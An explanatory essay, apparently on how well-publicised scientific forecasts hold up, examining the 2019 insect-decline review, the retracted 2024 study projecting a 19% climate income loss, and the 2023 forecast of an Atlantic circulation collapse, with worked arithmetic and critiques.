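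The conclusion is a projection because it depends on a condition about farming, and "the path of extinction" has no threshold that anyone could check. The 40% appears to be the share of species in decline, presented as the share that will die out. But a species that has lost a third of its numbers counts as threatened in the review, and it may survive indefinitely.

Sánchez-Bayo told Carrington that the review's strong language was not alarmist and that the authors "wanted to really wake people up". He justified the language by saying that 80% of insect biomass had disappeared in 25 to 30 years. One study found roughly that loss in German nature reserves. The review's own worldwide rate gives a loss of between 47% and 75% over that period, depending on how one applies it.

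### The arithmetic of 2.5%

In the same interview, Sánchez-Bayo said there would be a quarter fewer insects in 10 years, half as many in 50 years and none in 100. The table compares these figures with two projections based on a 2.5% yearly loss.

| Years from now | Sánchez-Bayo's statement | Losing 2.5% of what remains each year | Losing 2.5% of the original amount each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 22% | 25% |
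| 40 | not given | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 50% | 72% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 92% | 100% |

Neither rule gives all three of his figures. A compounding loss leaves far fewer insects after 50 years than he said, yet 8% remain after a century, while a straight-line loss at the same rate leaves none after 40 years. His figures for 50 and 100 years fit a straight-line loss of 1% a year, but that would remove only a tenth of insects in the first decade. The review's own figure of 1% a year is the share of species that newly go into decline each year. At that pace, every species would be declining after about 60 years, but none would have to be extinct.

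Sánchez-Bayo and Wyckhuys averaged only five estimates of biomass loss to get the 2.5%, which they applied to the whole world. They calculated yearly rates by dividing a study's total loss by its length in years. The next table shows this rate for four losses cited in the review, along with the yearly percentage that would produce the same total if the losses compounded.

| Insects and other arthropods measured | Total loss | Years | Total divided by years | Compounding rate |
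|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying insects, German reserves | 76% | 27 | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Ground-dwellers, Puerto Rican rainforest | 98% | 36 | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| Canopy-dwellers, Puerto Rican rainforest | 78% | 36 | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Ground beetles, Britain | 16% | 15 | 1.1% | 1.2% |

Dividing by years hides large differences. The German and Puerto Rican ground figures look almost the same at 2.8% and 2.7%, although 24% of the biomass was left in Germany and only 2% in Puerto Rico. A population that had disappeared entirely over 36 years would also show just 2.8%, because no study can produce a rate higher than 100 divided by its length. (The Puerto Rican losses are disputed too. Other ecologists who work in the same forest replied that its populations were not declining.)

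A rate calculated this way is a share of the original amount, so it applies only to a straight-line decline that starts when the study starts. On that line, the flying insects in the German reserves would have run out around 2024. The German team instead modeled biomass as falling by a constant percentage each year, so it would never reach zero.

Extending an average decline also ignores the fact that some insects are increasing. Suppose 90% of insect biomass belongs to species that decline by 3% a year and 10% to species that grow by 2%. The total starts out falling by 2.5% a year, but the growing species make up more of it every year, so it reaches its lowest point after about 52 years, at 46% of its original level, and then rises. The example shows only that an average decline need not lead to zero. Nobody should expect any species to grow by 2% a year for a century, and a world that had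 lost most of its insect species would be in a terrible state even with plenty of insects in it.

Thomas, Jones and Hartley make this objection with real data in *Insectageddon* (2019). In one study of British moths, 260 species declined and 160 increased significantly. In another study, which Sánchez-Bayo and Wyckhuys cite as agreeing with the German trend, the biomass of flying insects fell at only one of four British sites over 30 years.

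### Searching for declines

Sánchez-Bayo and Wyckhuys searched a database for scientific papers containing "insect", "declin" and "survey", with any ending on the first two. They got 653 results, few of which were long-term surveys, and found more papers through reference lists. They kept surveys that covered every species in a group, either across a large area or intensively in a smaller one over more than ten years.

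As Komonen, Halme and Kotiaho (2019) put it in *Alarmist by bad design*, "If you search for declines, you find declines." This selection bias can make a trend appear where none exists. For example, researchers might have published 200 long-term surveys, with insects falling by 2% a year in 100 of them and rising by 2% a year in the other 100. If the word "decline" appears in 90 of the papers on falling numbers and 20 of the papers on rising numbers, a search for it finds 110 papers. Of these, 82% show a decline, and their average is a loss of 1.3% a year, although the average across all 200 surveys is zero.

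Simmons, Balmford and colleagues (2019), in *Worldwide insect declines*, found that the review includes only one of two studies of grassland insects that the same German researchers published in 2012. It includes the study showing that leafhoppers and planthoppers had declined, but omits the one showing that Heteroptera, the true bugs, had increased. The review also mentions falling numbers of honey bees in the United States, Europe and Australia, but not that the number of hives worldwide has risen.

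Sánchez-Bayo replied by email to Gizmodo's *Bug Scientists Squash 'Insect Apocalypse' Paper* that "stable" and "increasing" have too many meanings to be useful search terms, and that researchers who study insects over long periods tend to use "decline" whatever they find. He added that more than half of the reports came from other sources and that all 73 surveys covered whole groups of species regardless of their trends.

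The last point is partly right, because the surveys covered whole groups and the review therefore includes insects that were doing well, such as the seven of 13 Czech ladybird species that increased. But covering whole groups removes the bias only within each survey. The search could still miss surveys in which most species were stable, and the reference lists of papers on declines tend to lead to more papers on declines. The review describes its material as 73 reports "on entomofauna declines".

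*Further evidence for a global decline of the entomofauna*, a 2020 follow-up by the same two authors, drew on 100 long-term studies. It reported that an average of 37% of species were declining and 18% were increasing, the latter mainly farm pests and nuisance insects. These percentages give little indication of how soon any of the declining species will disappear.

Even a neutral search can't remove every bias toward declines, since scientists may be more likely to submit a paper when they find one. *Drivers and pressures behind insect decline in Central and Western Europe* (2023) found more declines than increases in the published record and warned that this result could reflect such a bias.

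### From local losses to a global figure

The review's "extinction rate" of 10% is the share of species that nobody had recorded in a given place for more than 50 years. Like "collapse" in the fisheries forecast, "extinction" has a narrower meaning here than most readers would expect. In Flanders, 19 of the 64 native butterfly species (30%) have died out since 1834, but the review lists only one of Europe's more than 400 native butterfly species as extinct across the continent. Small areas lose species much more easily than continents do, and many of the species they lose still live elsewhere.

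A similar confusion affects the review's figure for threatened species. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) classifies species on its Red List partly by how much they have declined over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. Sánchez-Bayo and Wyckhuys used the IUCN's thresholds for the size of a decline but ignored the time limit, and they applied the thresholds to local and national populations. As Simmons and colleagues point out, a local decline of 80% over a century is very different from a global decline of 80% in ten years.

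Cardoso, Branco and colleagues (2019), in *Can we really predict a catastrophic worldwide decline of entomofauna*, add that the review's 75% threshold for critically endangered species is not in the IUCN guidelines, which use 80% or 90%. Komonen and colleagues checked a New Zealand beetle study the review had used and found that 24% of the species counted as vulnerable were actually "data deficient", which means nobody knew whether they were declining.

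The 73 reports also differed too much to pool easily. Some compared museum specimens with modern surveys, and others were national Red Lists that rely on expert opinion. Komonen and colleagues noticed that one was a four-year study of a single species of wood ant, which broke two of the review's own rules. Sánchez-Bayo and Wyckhuys called their method a meta-analysis, which normally weights each study's result by its precision. According to Cardoso and colleagues, the method was closer to vote-counting, which counts a small survey as much as a large one. Sánchez-Bayo and Wyckhuys ranked the causes of decline in a similar way, by how many reports mentioned each one, although many of those reports suggested a cause without testing it.

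Only three of the 73 studies came from the tropics, where most insect species live, and the data for China covered only managed honey bees. Sánchez-Bayo and Wyckhuys acknowledged that their sample was mostly European and North American, but argued that tropical insects would fare no differently because habitat loss and pollution happen everywhere.

The paper's own figures give little support for a worldwide rate of decline. The share of species in decline was 60% in the United Kingdom, 51% in North America and 44% in the rest of Europe, but 23% in all other regions, after the authors excluded a Brazilian study of orchid bees as an outlier. The difference was statistically significant. It may only reflect how few studies there were in those other regions, but in that case there are too few to support a worldwide rate.

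None of these critics denied that insects were in trouble. Wagner's *Global insect decline* (2019) credits the review as the first attempt to measure the scale and spread of the losses, and Simmons and colleagues call it a useful account of declines in Europe and North America. They objected to using the review as evidence of a global trend.

### The German traps

Much of the alarm about insects goes back to one set of measurements, made by volunteers from the Entomological Society Krefeld in western Germany. They had been trapping insects in protected areas since 1989 with Malaise traps, tent-like nets that funnel flying insects into a bottle of alcohol. Hallmann, Sorg and colleagues (2017), in *More than 75 percent decline over 27 years*, analysed 1,503 samples from 63 sites, containing 53.5 kg of insects. They estimated that the biomass caught between spring and autumn had fallen by 76%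 between 1989 and 2016, and the midsummer catch by 82%.

The design has several strengths. The traps were identical, the society weighed every catch the same way, and total biomass doesn't depend on which species someone chose to count. The team also tested whether changes in weather, land use or plant life around the traps could explain the decline, and found that they could not.

The main weakness is that few sites have long records. The volunteers trapped at 37 of the 63 sites in only one year, and at only six sites in more than two years, partly because constant trapping could reduce the insects. Some years had a single site, while 2014 had 23. The trend therefore comes mostly from comparing different places in different years, and it would overstate the decline if the early sites happened to be richer in insects. The model adjusts only for the habitat differences that the team measured.

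Mühlethaler, Köthe and colleagues (2024) provide an out-of-sample test in *No recovery in the biomass of flying insects over the last decade*, using almost the same methods in 21 reserves across Germany in 2020 and 2021. Catches were about as low as between 2007 and 2016. If the linear decline behind the 2.8% rate had continued, catches would have fallen to less than half the 2016 level.

So the losses had not reversed, but they had not continued at that pace either. The test is rough because it compared different reserves, and the change in catches at individual sites between the two years ranged from a 42% fall to a 51% rise. Müller and colleagues reported that biomass had recently risen again and explained both the fall and the rise by the weather, but Mühlethaler's team disputes their study.

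### How fast insects are declining elsewhere

Van Klink and colleagues made the broadest attempt at a global estimate in a 2020 paper in *Science*. They compiled 166 long-term surveys covering 1,676 sites, most of them in Europe and North America, and analyzed the insect counts instead of each paper's conclusions. They found that the abundance of land insects had fallen by about 9% per decade, while that of freshwater insects had risen by about 11%. The decline on land is less than half the 2019 review's rate, which compounds to 22% per decade.

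Gaume and Desquilbet have criticised this compilation for the opposite bias. They went back to the original studies and found that in more than half of them, researchers had deliberately changed the conditions or the sites had been strongly disturbed. They say these situations favoured increases more often than decreases. They also found errors in the insect counts, and freshwater data that included other animals, which made the rise look larger. If they are right, the freshwater increase is the least reliable part of the result, and the true decline on land may be steeper than 9%.

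Results from the United States are also mixed. *Insect Decline* (2021), a review for forensic scientists, cites a study by Crossley and colleagues that found no overall increase or decrease in US arthropods, the wider group that includes insects and spiders. But in 2025 Edwards and colleagues published in *Science* the largest analysis of American butterflies so far, covering 12.6 million butterflies from more than 76,000 surveys in 35 monitoring programmes. Total numbers fell by 22% between 2000 and 2020, and 13 times as many species declined as increased. Drawing on many programmes matters more here than the number of butterflies counted, because a flaw in one programme is unlikely to appear in all the others.

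Britain has some of the longest insect records. Two-thirds of its larger moth species declined between 1968 and 2002, according to work summarised in *Are insects declining and at what rate?* (2020), and 37% of 337 species had lost at least half their numbers by 2007, mostly in the south.

Some single sites show much larger losses. Science 2.0's *Canada's Long Point Bird Observatory Has 60% Fewer Insects* (2026) reports a decline of more than 60% in 50 years. Sockman (2025) measured a 72% fall in flying insects over 20 years in a remote Colorado mountain meadow. The meadow has little farming or building nearby, so local land use is an unlikely cause. But scientists often write up a site because something striking happened there, so such cases are a poor guide to the average.

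The table shows what would be left after a century if each of these declines continued at a constant percentage.

| Measurement | Observed decline | Yearly rate | Left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land insects, 2020 compilation | 9% per decade | 0.9% | 39% |
| US butterflies | 22% in 20 years | 1.2% | 29% |
| Long Point, Canada | 60% in 50 years | 1.8% | 16% |
| Flying insects, German reserves | 76% in 27 years | 5.1% | 0.5% |

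The last column extends records of roughly 20 to 50 years across a whole century, so it shouldn't be treated as a forecast. Even the mildest decline would be a disaster for birds, bats and many plants. But the results differ by a factor of nearly 80, even though they all assume a constant percentage decline, which may itself be wrong. Measurements this far apart can't show when insects would vanish.

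Counts of butterflies and moths and weights of trapped insects show that many insect groups in Europe and North America have declined seriously. This evidence comes from separate research groups using different methods, and it doesn't depend on the 2019 review. The evidence is weaker for freshwater insects, some of which may be recovering as rivers get cleaner, and sparsest for the tropics. Crocker (2026), in *Ecological dark matter*, writes that insect numbers are declining wherever scientists look, but that most insect life is in places nobody is actively monitoring.

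That gap also makes the 2019 forecast almost impossible to score. Sánchez-Bayo's first milestone, a quarter fewer insects within ten years, falls in 2029, but no one measured the world's insect biomass in 2019, so there will be no baseline for comparison.

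## The 2024 forecast that warming would cut world income by 19% by 2050

Governments' records of economic output are far more thorough than counts of insects. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany, used those records in *The economic commitment of climate change* (2024) to project that incomes would be 19% lower within 26 years than without climate change, whatever happened to emissions. The likely range was 11% to 29%.

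The paper appeared in *Nature*, and Carbon Brief counted it as the second most cited climate paper in the media that year. Within seven months, a network of central banks had built it into its climate scenarios. The authors retracted it in December 2025, after one critique traced much of the projected loss to faulty data from a single country and another showed that its uncertainty range was too narrow.

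### What the 19% refers to

The 19% loss is relative to what income would otherwise be in 2050, not to today's income. If income per person grew by 2% a year without that loss, an income of 100 today would reach 167 after 26 years. A 19% loss would reduce that to 136, which is still about a third more than today. This is equivalent to growth being about 0.8 percentage points lower every year.

The 19% is an average of regional percentage losses, weighted by population, according to PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025). It is not 19% of the world's total income, although news reports often described it as 19% of global GDP (gross domestic product, the total output of an economy). Suppose two regions have the same number of people. One earns 90 and loses 10%, and the other earns 10 and loses 28%. The average loss is 19%, but together they lose only 11.8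 out of 100. Kotz and colleagues projected similarly uneven losses, about 22% in South Asia and Africa and 11% in North America and Europe. They put the annual damage in 2049 at 38 trillion dollars, in 2005 prices adjusted for purchasing power.

### From local weather to world income

The researchers collected figures on economic output and weather for more than 1,600 regions, such as states and provinces, over the past 40 years. They used five measures of climate: average temperature, how much temperature varies from day to day, total precipitation, the number of wet days, and extreme daily rainfall.

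Hot countries tend to be poor, but that alone doesn't show that heat made them poor. The paper therefore uses a fixed-effects regression, which removes permanent differences between regions by comparing each region with its own record. It tests whether a region grows more slowly than usual after its weather changes. An economic slump doesn't cause a hot summer, so the weather is plausibly the cause of any consistent link.

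They then had to decide how long the damage lasts. Suppose a permanent warming of one degree lowers a region's growth by one percentage point in the year it happens. The table shows the loss after 26 years under three assumptions about the effect on growth in later years.

| How long growth stays one point lower | Income after 26 years, compared with no warming |
|---|---|
| One year | 1% lower |
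| Ten years | 10% lower |
| Permanently | 23% lower |

Kotz and colleagues tested how long weather changes affect economic growth by including changes from up to ten earlier years. They found effects for about 8 to 10 years after a change in temperature and about 4 years after a change in precipitation. They called their approach conservative because it doesn't assume that damage to growth continues forever.

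Finally, they combined these effects with 21 climate models, each run on a low and a very high emissions path. Average temperature alone gave a loss of 13% by 2049, and day-to-day variability accounted for most of the rest. They got the range by repeating the calculation many times with different climate models, different numbers of past years, and resampled data. The range is "likely" in the IPCC's sense, so it leaves out about a third of the results.

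The projected losses on the two emissions paths were statistically indistinguishable until 2049, so the paper described the world as already committed to them. After that, the losses diverged. On the higher path, whose plausibility other researchers dispute, projected world output in 2100 was about 62% lower than it would be without climate change.

The last figure relies on much more extrapolation from the historical pattern than the 19% does. The regressions measure how economies respond to ordinary swings in the weather, and by 2100 the highest path is several degrees warmer than anything in the data. Kotz and colleagues focused on the next 26 years partly because they doubted that historical relationships would hold for much longer.

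### One country's figures

During peer review, the results looked too large to one of the paper's anonymous reviewers, who had "a hard time in believing the results" but later approved publication. The 62% also looked too large to the economist Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University, who told AFP in *Major climate GDP study under review after facing challenge* that "most people think that 20 percent is a very big number".

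Hsiang and two graduate students repeated the analysis, leaving out one country at a time. Removing Uzbekistan cut the projected loss from 19% to 6% in 2050 and from 62% to 23% in 2100, while removing almost any other country barely changed the result, according to *This climate study made a big error*, a *Washington Post* report reprinted in the Daily Herald. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang published the finding in *Nature* in August 2025, in *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*.

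Bad data from one small country can distort an estimate based on more than 1,600 regions. Suppose researchers record the growth of 1,000 regions in one warm year and one cool year, and true growth is 2% everywhere in both years. Ten of the regions belong to one country, and a clerical error gives them growth of −90% in the warm year. The warm-year average falls to about 1.1%, so heat appears to cut growth by nearly half although it has no effect. Leaving out any other ten regions barely changes this false result, but leaving out the faulty ten removes it. Researchers can therefore find such an error by repeating the analysis with one country left out each time.

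Uzbekistan's figures contained errors of about this size, showing output falling by almost 90% in 2000 and rising by more than 90% in some regions in 2010. According to the World Bank, the country's yearly growth over the past 40 years ranged from −0.2% to 7.7%. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the problem to the income figures for 1995 to 1999, which were converted into local currency at the market exchange rate instead of at purchasing power parity, a rate that allows for differences in prices. From 2000 the data came from Uzbekistan's own statistical agency, so the change of source looked like an economic collapse. This explains the fall in 2000 but does not seem to explain the jumps in 2010.

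Researchers had reason to look for such errors. In *Uncertain impacts on economic growth when stabilizing global temperatures* (2018), Pretis, Schwarz and colleagues found 81 outlying country-years in a similar analysis, when chance would produce about 7. They suggested measurement errors or the collapse of the Soviet Union as possible causes. In *Statistical learning for climate-GDP panels* (2026), Schötz, Hassel and Otto found that an older version of the regional dataset showed Madrid losing almost 90% of its output per person in 1995, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point. A later version shows growth of 5% instead.

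Deleting every extreme value would be a mistake too, because some are real. Iraq's output per person fell by 65% in 1991, during the Gulf War. Someone has to look up what happened in each case, which is feasible because a dataset like this has few implausible growth rates.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a frequent critic of how climate researchers use extreme scenarios, notes in *Too Big to Fail* that once the faulty Uzbek data are corrected, the projected damages are not only smaller but not statistically different from zero at any time this century. The remaining data are therefore consistent with no loss, but also with substantial losses.

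### Twenty regions in one economy

Christof Schötz, a statistician at the Technical University of Munich who also works at PIK, criticised the study's uncertainty range in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change* (2025). Schötz notes that the study divided countries into regions, about 20 per country on average, which gave it roughly ten times as many observations as a country-level analysis but less than ten times as much information.

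Suppose a country has a banking crisis in an unusually hot year, and all 20 of its regions slump together. A method that treats the regions as independent counts 20 cases of heat followed by poor growth, even though a single crisis unrelated to the heat caused all 20 slumps. A few such coincidences can make a chance pattern look like a firm result.

Schötz found that the growth the model left unexplained had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country, where 1 would mean they moved in perfect step. With that correlation, an average over 20 regions is about as precise as one over 1.5 independent regions, so assuming independence would make the reported range about 3.7 times too narrow. This is the worst case, in which all 20 regions also have the same weather. Real regions differ in their weather, so the study's error was smaller.

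Schötz reran the analysis with methods that allow for the correlation. Average temperature, the most important variable in the original, no longer had a significant effect on growth. The range of projected losses became much wider, and losses on the low and high emissions paths could not be told apart before 2100.

The problem also affects the central estimate. Kotz and colleagues used significance tests and related measures of fit to decide how many past years to include, and including more years makes the projected losses larger. Those tests relied on the same assumption of independence. After Schötz corrected them, the results were evidence against including many past years, and by one measure a model with no climate variables scored best.

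Schötz's result exposes a weakness in the claim that losses until 2049 are "independent of future emission choices". "The economic commitment of climate change" based that claim on the date when its estimates for the two emissions paths first became statistically distinguishable. Failing to distinguish two estimates doesn't show that they are equal, and the date comes later when the data are noisier. By the same reasoning, Schötz's version would imply that losses for the rest of the century don't depend on emissions. A better argument for a near-term commitment, which doesn't rely on economic data, is that carbon dioxide builds up slowly, so different emissions paths lead to similar temperatures for the next couple of decades.

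### The revision and the retraction

Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism and posted a new analysis in August 2025, on the day Hsiang's critique appeared. They corrected the Uzbek figures, removed growth rates that spanned a change of data source, and added a term to the model for curved long-term economic trends. They also allowed for correlation between regions within 500 km of each other.

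| | Original, 2024 | Revised, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average income loss by mid-century | 19% | 17% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Yearly damage by mid-century | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2°C | 6 times | 5 times |
| Probability that losses on the two emissions paths differ by 2050 | 99% | 90% |

*Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They thanked the critics by name in their *Retraction Note* (2025). In a statement to Retraction Watch (2025), they said that three conclusions still agreed with the wider literature: climate change does substantial economic harm, the harm outweighs the cost of ambitious emission cuts, and it falls hardest on poor countries that have contributed least to warming. Kotz told St. John, in *Researchers slightly lower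 study's estimate of drop in global income*, that the heart of the study was unchanged.

Hsiang objected that the PIK researchers had reached 17% by changing the method as well as the data, and said that "science doesn't work by changing the setup" of an experiment to get the desired answer. The new trend term is a respectable choice, and Hsiang's own 2015 study with Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel used a similar one, but the PIK researchers chose it after learning that their result depended on one country. Because their 17% combines the data correction with the added controls, it doesn't show how much of the original loss would remain after the correction alone. PIK reports that leaving out Uzbekistan now gives an estimate inside the main range. That is a weak test because the range runs from 6% to 31%, so even the 6% that the original model gave without Uzbekistan would sit at its edge.

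Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved the correlation problem either. The authors said they chose 500 km because correlations faded with distance. But Schötz had found an average correlation of 0.66 between regions of the same country more than 1,000 km apart, about the same as for closer ones. For regions of different countries less than 1,000 km apart, it was only 0.17. National borders matter much more than distance, which makes sense if regions of a country share a currency, a government and a banking system. An average over all distant pairs would hide this, because most of them lie in different countries. In PIK's statement (2025), the authors replied that they had also published ranges with a 1,000 km cut-off and with whole countries grouped together, as Schötz had suggested.

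Of the three conclusions, the comparison with the cost of cutting emissions would hold even if the loss were much smaller. If the dollar damage shrinks in proportion, a 6% loss comes to about 12 trillion dollars a year, still twice the paper's 6 trillion estimate for the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. But according to the paper, the losses before mid-century will happen on either emissions path, so spending the 6 trillion wouldn't prevent them. The benefits of cutting emissions come mostly later, when the estimates are least certain. The paper also states that the comparison is not a formal cost-benefit analysis.

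No journal had published a revised version by early December 2026, a year after the retraction. The authors have updated *Author correction of "The economic commitment of climate change"*, the manuscript they posted in August 2025, and PIK still says they will resubmit.

### How central banks used the paper

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios that banks use to test how climate change might affect them. The scenarios use a damage function, a formula that converts changes in the climate into lost output. In November 2024, the network replaced its old function, which used only average temperature, with the one from Kotz and colleagues (NGFS 2024). Projected losses in 2050 rose from 5% to 15% of world output under current policies and from 2% to 7% if the world cuts net emissions to zero by then. The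 network attributed most of the increase to the longer-lasting effects of climate shocks, the part of the model that Schötz's corrected tests do not support.

The network did warn users that the projections had a wide confidence interval and left out adaptation and tipping points. When the critiques appeared in 2025, it told them that the paper's revision had "limited impacts on results", based on an analysis that had not yet been peer reviewed. After the retraction, NGFS (2025) asked users to take it into account and said its scenarios "are not forecasts". That is true of the emissions paths, which are assumptions, but the damage function is an estimate of how economies respond to the weather, and it can be wrong whichever path the world follows.

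The network's short-term scenarios, and its figures on the costs of moving away from fossil fuels, mostly did not depend on the paper. The network promised to use a new method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. They were not on its publication list as of late October.

### How far the published estimates differ

Without Uzbekistan, the study's figures are close to earlier ones. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel estimated in 2015 that unchecked warming would make average world income about 23% lower in 2100. The table compares several estimates of losses, each relative to a world without climate change.

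| Estimate | Period or warming | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest models cited in *Recalibrating climate risk* | 3°C | 2% |
| NGFS, old damage function | 2050, current policies | 5% |
| Kotz and colleagues, without Uzbekistan | 2050 | 6% |
| NGFS, new damage function | 2050, current policies | 15% |
| Kotz and colleagues, revised | Mid-century | 17% |
| Kotz and colleagues, original | 2049 | 19% |
| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel | 2100, highest emissions | 23% |
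| Kotz and colleagues, without Uzbekistan | 2100, highest emissions | 23% |
| NGFS, new damage function | 2100, 3°C | 30% |
| Kotz and colleagues, original | 2100, highest emissions | 62% |

The 2% and 30% figures are both for about 3°C of warming. According to Altiorem's summary of *Recalibrating climate risk*, the low figures come from models that use only the global average temperature and assume smooth changes. The 30% figure, cited in Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*, comes from the retracted study's damage function.

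Some of the variation comes from accounting choices. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) compared several studies within one model. Making the results comparable required substituting the temperature paths the original studies used and removing damages from before 2020.

In *Climate economics isn't broken*, the EDHEC Climate Institute defends the field and says that its own projections of large losses, which don't use the faulty Uzbek figures, match those of Kotz and colleagues "in sign and order of magnitude". This supports the claim that warming is costly, but it can't settle the dispute over the size of the losses, because 6% and 17% are within the same order of magnitude. The institute also describes a critique by Hopper, published by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks. Hopper argues that adding up the effects of many past years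 without letting them fade exaggerates the damage. The banks have an interest in lower estimates, but this objection concerns the same part of the model that Schötz questioned on statistical grounds.

Schötz and colleagues tested how well more than 700 climate variables predicted economic growth in 203 countries, using data held out when the models were fitted. Average temperature, the basis of most published estimates, had almost no predictive power. A measure of humidity did best, but still predicted growth poorly. Wars, financial crises and policy changes move economies so much from year to year that a real effect of warming could easily go undetected.

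The evidence that heat harms the economy is firmer where researchers measure the damage directly, such as in crop yields and the output of outdoor workers. But these studies cover only parts of the economy, and adding up their results requires assumptions about trade, migration and adaptation. Even a sound total would leave out costs such as deaths, which do not appear in GDP. In September 2026 the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics still described the existing estimates as "fragmented, incomplete and deeply uncertain" when it introduced *Comprehensive national climate damage assessments framework applied to the UK*.

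## The 2023 forecast that the Atlantic circulation would collapse around mid-century

The central banks that used the retracted income study warned that their damage estimates left out tipping points. One of the most feared is a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north and cold deep water south. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) estimated that the circulation would pass its tipping point around the middle of this century, with a 95% confidence interval of 2025 to 2095, which they later corrected to 2037 to 2109. Both work at the University of Copenhagen, Peter Ditlevsen at the Niels Bohr Institute and Susanne Ditlevsen at the mathematics institute.

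Several of the forecast's sharpest critics think that the circulation has been losing stability for a century. They object to the date.

### Why the circulation might tip

Warm, salty water flows north near the surface of the Atlantic, loses heat to the air, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south at depth. *Atlantic overturning* describes the Atlantic as peculiar in carrying heat north across the equator, while the Indian and Pacific Oceans carry it away from the equator towards both poles. Northern Europe's climate is mild partly because of the heat the Atlantic carries north.

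The current also carries the salt that helps the northern water sink. If warming, rain or meltwater makes that water lighter, less of it sinks, the current slows, and less salt arrives from the south, which makes the northern water lighter still. The oceanographer Henry Stommel showed that a circulation like this could have an "on" state and an "off" state. Past some threshold the slowdown would continue on its own, and returning to the earlier climate might not be enough to restart the flow. A collapse would sharply cool northern Europe and shift the tropical rains southwards.

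Nobody knows where the threshold is, or whether the real ocean has one. Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004. *Key drivers of large scale changes*, a review of North Atlantic research, cites an estimate that scientists need 29 to 67 years of such data to detect a decline with 90% confidence. They would have to wait until between 2033 and 2071, and the forecast collapse could have begun by then. The Ditlevsens therefore looked for an indirect warning sign in older records.

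### Critical slowing down

A ball at the bottom of a steep bowl rolls back quickly after a push. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball takes longer to return, and random pushes carry it further from the middle. Physicists call this slower return critical slowing down, and it happens to many systems as they approach a tipping point. In measurements taken over time, it raises both the variance, which is the size of the swings around the average, and the autocorrelation, which is how closely each value resembles the one before it.

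These changes can be a sign that a system has become less stable, but they aren't enough to tell whether it has a tipping point, because a system with only one stable state can also start to recover more slowly from disturbances and never tip.

The signs also take a long time to measure. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, looked for them in a climate model whose circulation they knew would collapse. They could detect the signs up to 250 years before the collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

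### How the Ditlevsens reached their date

The Ditlevsens used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as a proxy for the strength of the AMOC. The temperatures came from the subpolar gyre, a part of the North Atlantic south of Greenland that should lag behind global warming if the AMOC brings it less heat. The Ditlevsens removed the seasonal cycle and subtracted twice the average warming of the world's oceans, reasoning that northern seas would otherwise warm faster than the average.

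They modelled this proxy, X, with the equation

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ) dt + σ dB

where λ stands for whatever is pushing the circulation towards collapse, dB is random noise of strength σ, and A and m are constants. While λ is negative, X has a stable level above m and an unstable level the same distance below it. As λ rises, the two levels approach each other. When λ reaches zero they merge and disappear, and X falls without limit.

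Near the stable level, X recovers from a disturbance at a rate of 2√(A|λ|), and its variance is σ² divided by twice that rate. As λ approaches zero, X recovers more slowly and its variance grows, a pattern called critical slowing down.

The Ditlevsens assumed that λ was constant until a certain year and has risen in a straight line since. The best fit put that year at 1924. On these assumptions the square of the recovery rate falls by the same amount every year, and extending that line to zero gives the date of collapse. The 1960 population formula worked in much the same way, except that the quantity falling to zero was one divided by the number of people.

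The table shows the fitted equation's values from 1924 to the year before it tips. The recovery time is how long a disturbance takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size.

| Year | Recovery time | Variance compared with 1924 |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 3.9 months | 1.0 |
| 1990 | 5.5 months | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 7.9 months | 2.0 |
| 2044 | 12.5 months | 3.2 |
| 2056 | 45 months | 11.5 |

Most of the change comes just before the collapse, so the forecast depends on detecting a fairly modest rise in variance over the past century and then trusting the equation to predict the steep change that follows.

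This calculation, which used variance and autocorrelation within a moving 55-year window, gave 2057. The Ditlevsens also used maximum likelihood, which finds the constants that make the observed record most probable, and it originally gave 2057 too. For the 95% interval, they simulated 1,000 records from the fitted equation, which assumes that the circulation will tip. They then estimated a tipping date from each record and took the range that held the middle 95% of those dates.

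The forecast date is when the circulation's present state would stop being stable. Random disturbances could tip the circulation before then, and the Ditlevsens acknowledged that the collapse might be partial.

### The moving interval

One of the paper's reviewers thought it "ill-advised" to write "around 2057", according to the journal's *Peer Review File*, because the number suggested unwarranted precision and invited misleading headlines. The Ditlevsens agreed and wrote "around mid-century" in the abstract. Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* still treated the ends of the interval as firm limits, saying that the circulation could shut down as early as 2025 and "no later than 2095", although a 95% interval allows for earlier and later dates.

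In September 2024 Susanne Ditlevsen posted corrected code in an archive titled *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*. In one step of the maximum-likelihood calculation, the original code had partly used the previous month's temperature instead of the current one. Fixing the error moved the estimated collapse date from 2057 to 2065. The journal published the *Author Correction* in August 2025, the year the publicity had given as the earliest possible date for a collapse.

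An eight-year shift is small for a forecast of this kind. Different choices of method have moved the interval much further, as the second half of the next table shows.

| Version of the calculation | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscript as submitted | 2057 | 2034–2128 |
| Manuscript after the first review | 2057 | 2021–2079 |
| Published paper, July 2023 | 2057 | 2025–2095 |
| Corrected paper, August 2025 | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
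| Corrected, subtracting global warming once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Critics' version without a penalty term | not given | 2042–2834 |
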